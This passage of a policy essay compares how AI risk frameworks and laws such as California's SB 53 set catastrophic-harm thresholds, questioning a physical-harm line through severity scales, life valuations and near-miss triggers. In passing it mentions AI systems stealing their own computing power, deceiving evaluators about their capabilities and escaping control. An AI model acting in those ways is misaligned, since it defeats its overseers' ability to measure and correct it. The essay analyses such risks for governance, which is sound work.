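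Researchers often separate existential risks from social ones by asking how far the damage spreads and whether people can recover. Kasirzadeh argues that a recoverable harm can reduce a society's ability to recover from the next one. If so, a framework that dismisses each harm as recoverable could judge every one correctly and still miss their combined danger. However, her scenario includes new pathogens as well as attacks on power grids, so it isn't purely digital, and frameworks already try to cover both threats.

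Dropping the requirement of a physical effect would do little to address the harm in either account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a process with no single responsible agent or defining event. It therefore falls outside a single-incident rule like SB 53's, and Meta openly excludes catastrophic harms that unfold gradually. Capability thresholds rely on testing individual models, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account the harm could occur even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. If they are right, the remedy probably lies mostly in tax, labour and constitutional law, and only slightly in AI companies' risk frameworks.

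### The "normal technology" reply

Narayanan and Kapoor think such effects will be slow enough for institutions to respond. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Similarly, factories saw little gain in productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around the new motors.

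Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially cautious about using AI where mistakes could do serious harm. The American health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't let them learn from repeated crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will give an AI system power only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early, when it could do little harm.

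"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust are more important than sudden takeover. It differs from Kasirzadeh in putting less weight on attackers and more on "the current path of capitalism", and in doubting that the result would be existential.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In its view, the most important users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and the laboratories can immediately use a new model to build the next. It concedes that factories and robots face more barriers.

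Some of this dispute is about what to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by February 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor had answered a similar claim by counting hours instead of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Hours are probably the better measure for gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence when organisations stop needing their work.

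Slow adoption is a poor defence against theft and sabotage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. The same must be true of an AI system that steals its own computing power. Their answer to these threats depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power companies find their security flaws, and to pay outsiders who report others.

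The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would stop a far more capable opponent. It argues that good passwords stop most criminals but wouldn't stop a first-rate intelligence agency, so developers need to make sure that AI systems don't become hostile. This disagreement depends on how capable AI becomes. Neither side gives much reason to treat physical harm differently, since the security measures in question protect computers.

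Physical bottlenecks complicate the case for drawing a line at physical influence. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each step. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. An attack through software has far fewer such steps. If thresholds are meant to make up for missing barriers, this is an argument for stricter rules on digital capabilities.

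Predictions about AI's digital harms have a mixed record. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that AI manipulation of elections had not materialised as many people had predicted, while harm from AI companions and flattering chatbots had surprised most observers. In their own essay, they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations. These results don't refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that getting people to give up a small bonus to charity is a weak test of such persuasion.

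Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, and governments may respond, long before the feared outcome. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

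Past technologies have provoked unions, strikes and new laws, so a forecast in which resistance always fails needs more support than either Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues give it. This criticism applies more to Kasirzadeh, in whose account citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, than to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and resist, and explain why they might fail. However, people must see a harm to resist it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that good economic statistics would help to hide it.

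### What physical effect stands in for

Most of the defence of a physical line is really about irreversibility, measurability or speed. Physical effect matches each of these imperfectly:

| Property | Where physical effect is a good guide | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Death and lasting injury | A dented car is repairable, and a leaked medical file isn't |
| Measurability | A crash with a known victim | Ransomware deaths show up only in statistics, while banks record every transfer |
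| Speed | An explosion | Plastic particles build up slowly in people's bodies, and a faulty update stops airlines within hours |

Someone might still hold that bodily harm is inherently worse than any financial loss, regardless of these properties. That view supports distinguishing bodily harm from other harms, but it does not justify treating a burnt warehouse as worse than an emptied bank account of the same value.

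A capability threshold would work better if it named irreversibility directly instead of separating physical from digital harm. The main practical advantage of a physical line is that deaths can be counted, but no harm has yet occurred when a developer tests a model. The developer has to forecast the harm anyway, and can also forecast whether people could undo it. The drawback is that irreversibility is vague. OpenAI and Meta, for example, interpret "instantaneous or irremediable" differently.

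An incident trigger needs a condition that staff can check within days. They can often check for an injury that quickly but usually can't for "irreversible harm", so replacing the injury condition with one for irreversible harm could make the rule worse. But non-physical triggers can also be clear, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a non-physical scale for loss of control, running from normal operation at level 0 to a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms at level 5.

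Gradual disempowerment would remain difficult to address under any of these rules. It would count as irreversible harm if it happened, but its early stages would look like ordinary automation, so a developer would have no clear point at which to report it.

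## Thresholds that do not depend on physical effect

Rating every kind of harm on one scale would stop a framework from giving extra weight to physical harm. Other designs limit the probability of a loss, or apply before anyone has suffered one. Each design has problems, and they give different results for some of the cases already described.

### One scale for ten kinds of harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks was likely to be by 2030. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published, defines every level for ten kinds of harm. Four of them show how it works:

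| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | A contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
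| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Global loss of privacy |

A leak of a whole country's medical records would be Severe on this scale, although it doesn't fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company could require the same safeguards at level 4 for every kind of harm.

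This works only if the levels are equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts used whichever level was highest. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried out reporting rules on ten incidents and found a drawback in rating each kind of harm separately. In one incident, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The incident reached level 3 for several kinds of harm but level 4 for none, and the method had no way to combine the scores.

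### What existing thresholds imply about the value of a life

A threshold that lists both deaths and dollars implies an exchange rate between them. That rate can be compared with the value of a statistical life, the official figure American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In an example from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk and is not the price of any particular person's life.

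The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

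| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person | Compared with $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT scale, Catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 | Less than a hundredth |
| xAI | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 times |
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI, lowest reading | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million | 7 times |

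California's rate is within the health department's range, so the size of its financial threshold doesn't put financial harm at much of a disadvantage. The size of OpenAI's threshold does put it at a substantial disadvantage. At $14.2 million each, 2,000 deaths would come to about $28 billion, but a purely financial loss has to be seven times that amount to count as severe. If "thousands" is read as 5,000, the ratio falls to a little under three.

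The MIT scale has the opposite bias. It puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths, which would amount to $14.2 trillion at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. Treating different kinds of harm in parallel can therefore distort the comparison between them more than OpenAI's definition does.

These rates are rough, because nobody chose the figures as prices, and California's rate doubled as a side effect of a change to the casualty threshold.

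Kearsley's central value for a year of life in full health is $726,000, at a 3% discount rate. A serious injury that took five such years from someone would therefore be valued at about $3.6 million, and 50 of them at about $180 million. California's threshold for financial harm is more than five times that amount.

The official values also describe small risks spread over many people. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once. Multiplying $14.2 million by 50 may therefore understate how much society wants to avoid a disaster.

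### Limits on probability and loss

Koessler and colleagues proposed risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given size may be. A company would choose this limit, map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where it estimates the risk would exceed the limit.

Measuring risks by expected loss lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance per year that its model will contribute to a $10 billion fraud. The expected loss is $100 million a year, equivalent to about seven deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the company would never accept seven expected deaths a year from its model helping with weapons, it is treating the two risks differently and should be able to explain why.

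For harms with no obvious price, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing a scenario in words and limiting its probability. Its example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company could set a similar limit for covert election interference without putting a dollar value on a fair election.

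Campos and colleagues then turn each limit into two measurements, one of the danger and one of the safeguards. For example, experts might identify the hacking tasks a model would have to be able to do to make a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. Once a model can do those tasks, its safeguards must meet a set standard, or development stops.

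Developers have been slow to adopt such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and there are few past incidents to check them against. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate each step towards the harm, so that nobody can easily adjust the total.

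### The Berkeley proposals

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk. These include persuasion, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, as well as weapons, cyberattack and model autonomy. The paper's definition of intolerable risk covers economic loss and harm from a chain of related events, so the harm need not be physical or come from a single incident.

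Some of the thresholds describe abilities that a developer can test. For example, a model crosses the deception threshold if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety.

Some of these thresholds would be hard for a developer to use. AI systems cross the threshold for socioeconomic disruption if they can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to subsist. A developer cannot test for this before release, because it depends on what governments do. The threshold for toxic content, by contrast, includes any model that complies with requests for illegal toxic content. On a literal reading, a single successful request would be enough to cross it.

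Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds some way below the point of severe harm, because tests miss abilities and users get around safeguards. They also suggest that a firm line may be justified earlier for weapons than for cyberattack, because physical defences usually cost more and take longer than software patches. This is a good reason to be stricter about weapons, but it depends on how quickly people can defend themselves, so it would also justify an early line for a digital attack that no patch could stop.

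### Triggers that need no harm

Capability thresholds already apply before any harm occurs, and Gomez and colleagues propose similar rules for incident reports. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control would each require immediate escalation to international authorities, even if nobody had been harmed.

Proponents of thresholds that do not depend on physical effect cite the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require governments to report any case of smallpox. They think this kind of rule makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can observe both the cause and the harm. A stolen model fits the last condition especially well because the developer may notice the copying, but any victims will be somewhere else.

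Thresholds can also cover near misses, a broader category. In one of the ten incidents, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 out of 5, but the potential harm at 4 or 5 if an attacker had found the database first. The incident triggered an alert under their near-miss rule, but would not have done so under a rule based on actual harm.

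Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and international banking rules include near-miss data in risk management. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Policy researchers have started to treat this as a gap, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges official reporting systems partly on whether they cover near misses. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed threshold for what counts as a near miss.

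### Adding linked events together

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European financial firms must already add together small computer incidents that share a root cause. The law measures seriousness partly by the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, the number of countries involved and the financial impact.

A similar rule for AI could treat the $300 billion of scams as one event if the same model had made them possible. The rule would work less well if the criminals had used a dozen models, because each developer would know only about its own share. Gomez and colleagues think developers would need to exchange anonymised data to recognise the pattern.

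Some harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The number doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, but if it caused even some of them, there would be no single incident to report. A trigger that applied whenever such harm was present would stay active indefinitely.

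Gomez and colleagues borrow their solution from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could similarly report an unusual rise in signs of distress among its users. But a high, steady level of harm could come to be treated as normal, so they also propose fixed limits, which someone still has to choose.

### Six events under four rules

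The table below assumes that an AI system caused each event. The first two rules use California's numbers, single-incident rule and equity exemption, but leave out its list of conduct. An event counts on the MIT scale if it is rated Severe or above. The last rule requires a report when an AI system breaks into other people's computers, escapes control or comes close to causing much greater harm.

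| Event | More than 50 deaths | Deaths, or over $1 billion in property | MIT scale | Capability or near-miss trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | No | Probably | Yes, for financial loss | Yes |
| CrowdStrike failure | No | Doubtful, because machines and files survived | Yes, for financial loss | Only as a near miss |
| Ransomware at 163 American hospitals | No, unless someone adds the attacks together | No, unless someone adds the attacks together | No for each attack, yes for all of them | Yes |
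| 2010 flash crash | No | No | Depends on how one counts the loss | Yes, as a near miss |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| One-point opinion shift | No | No | No | Only if it covers hidden persuasion |

Counting only deaths leaves out every event except, possibly, the hospital attacks. Counting property as well adds NotPetya, and the MIT scale adds CrowdStrike because it counts any financial loss. Neither covers the break-in at Hugging Face, where the losses were small. Only a trigger that doesn't depend on the harm done would cover it.

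For the hospital attacks, whether events are counted together matters more than the kind of harm, because only the combined death toll may have exceeded 50. On the MIT scale, the combined attacks become Severe because of roughly $245 million in lost revenue. The estimated 42 to 77 deaths remain Substantial, a perverse result of the low dollar value the scale implies for each death. A rule like DORA's wouldn't combine the attacks unless they shared a root cause, such as help from the same AI model.

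The flash crash could be rated at any of three levels, depending on which loss is measured. It would be Catastrophic if measured by the $1 trillion peak fall in share values, Severe if measured by the money that passed between traders, and Substantial if measured by a lasting loss of tens of millions of dollars. A near-miss trigger avoids this problem because a regulator can ask for an explanation before anyone has agreed on the loss.

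The MIT scale includes harm to democracy, but it puts election interference at level 2 (Minor), alongside a financial loss of up to $1 million. A hidden instruction that changed the result of a vote might therefore count as Minor. The capability or near-miss trigger could cover the instruction itself.

That trigger covers the most events, but it is a poor measure of how bad they were. The result is the same for NotPetya and for the far less costly break-in at Hugging Face. The trigger is therefore more suitable for requiring a report than for deciding whether a company must withdraw a model.

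### Objections to broader thresholds

Many of the levels on a broad scale are vague. Two careful people could disagree about whether an event was "widespread" discrimination or "systemic oppression", which are at different levels of the MIT scale. The numbers are also only ranks, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses incidents rated on the same ten kinds of harm, treats them that way. Level 4 isn't twice as bad as level 2, so adding a privacy score to a property score has no clear meaning.

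Physical harm has better scales than digital disruption, which is an advantage for physical triggers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) had to use analysts' opinions about national security to measure how serious driverless-car incidents were. It recommends validated scales such as KABCO, which American road-safety officials use to grade crashes from property damage to death. But DORA shows that digital disruption also has measures that staff can check, such as hours of lost service.

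Broader triggers also produce more reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn about the burden on the people who write and read them, and about operators having to handle too many automated alerts. The burden depends on the form. If ten developers each filed 100 near-miss reports a month, and an official spent two hours on each, the work would require about a dozen full-time staff. At two days per report, it would require nearly a hundred. But some researchers argue that only a wide collection of reports can reveal harms that look trivial individually.

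Raman and colleagues argue that if capability thresholds treated any measurable increase in a dangerous ability as intolerable, developers would have a reason to run less sensitive tests.

Putting a price on different harms is controversial even within one government. The health department's highest value for a statistical life is more than three times its lowest. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) criticised the EPA for no longer counting the value of lives saved, previously about $11.7 million each, when it assesses air pollution rules. The product safety regulator had proposed doubling the value for children, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes an expert who saw "no sound rationale" for the regulator's approach.

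Valuing lives across countries is harder still, because Kearsley's method raises the value of a life in proportion to income. Using it worldwide would make a death in a poor country count for less. Kasirzadeh asks what principles should guide such valuations across regions, and who has the authority to choose them. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to release a model. That is a good reason to make the judgements public, but it doesn't justify leaving them to the companies alone. Koessler and colleagues themselves consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

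The most practical danger is that a threshold becomes too broad to help anyone choose. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. With practical precautions, they still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance. These are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the scale's low financial bar may have raised them. But by these estimates, a company that paused work whenever a risk had a 5% chance of causing catastrophe would have to pause for every risk on the list.

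Older industries reduce this problem by using two limits. The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth, a principle that began in British safety law. An AI regulator could set the lower limit broadly enough to include financial and political harm without requiring a company to stop work each time a model crossed it.
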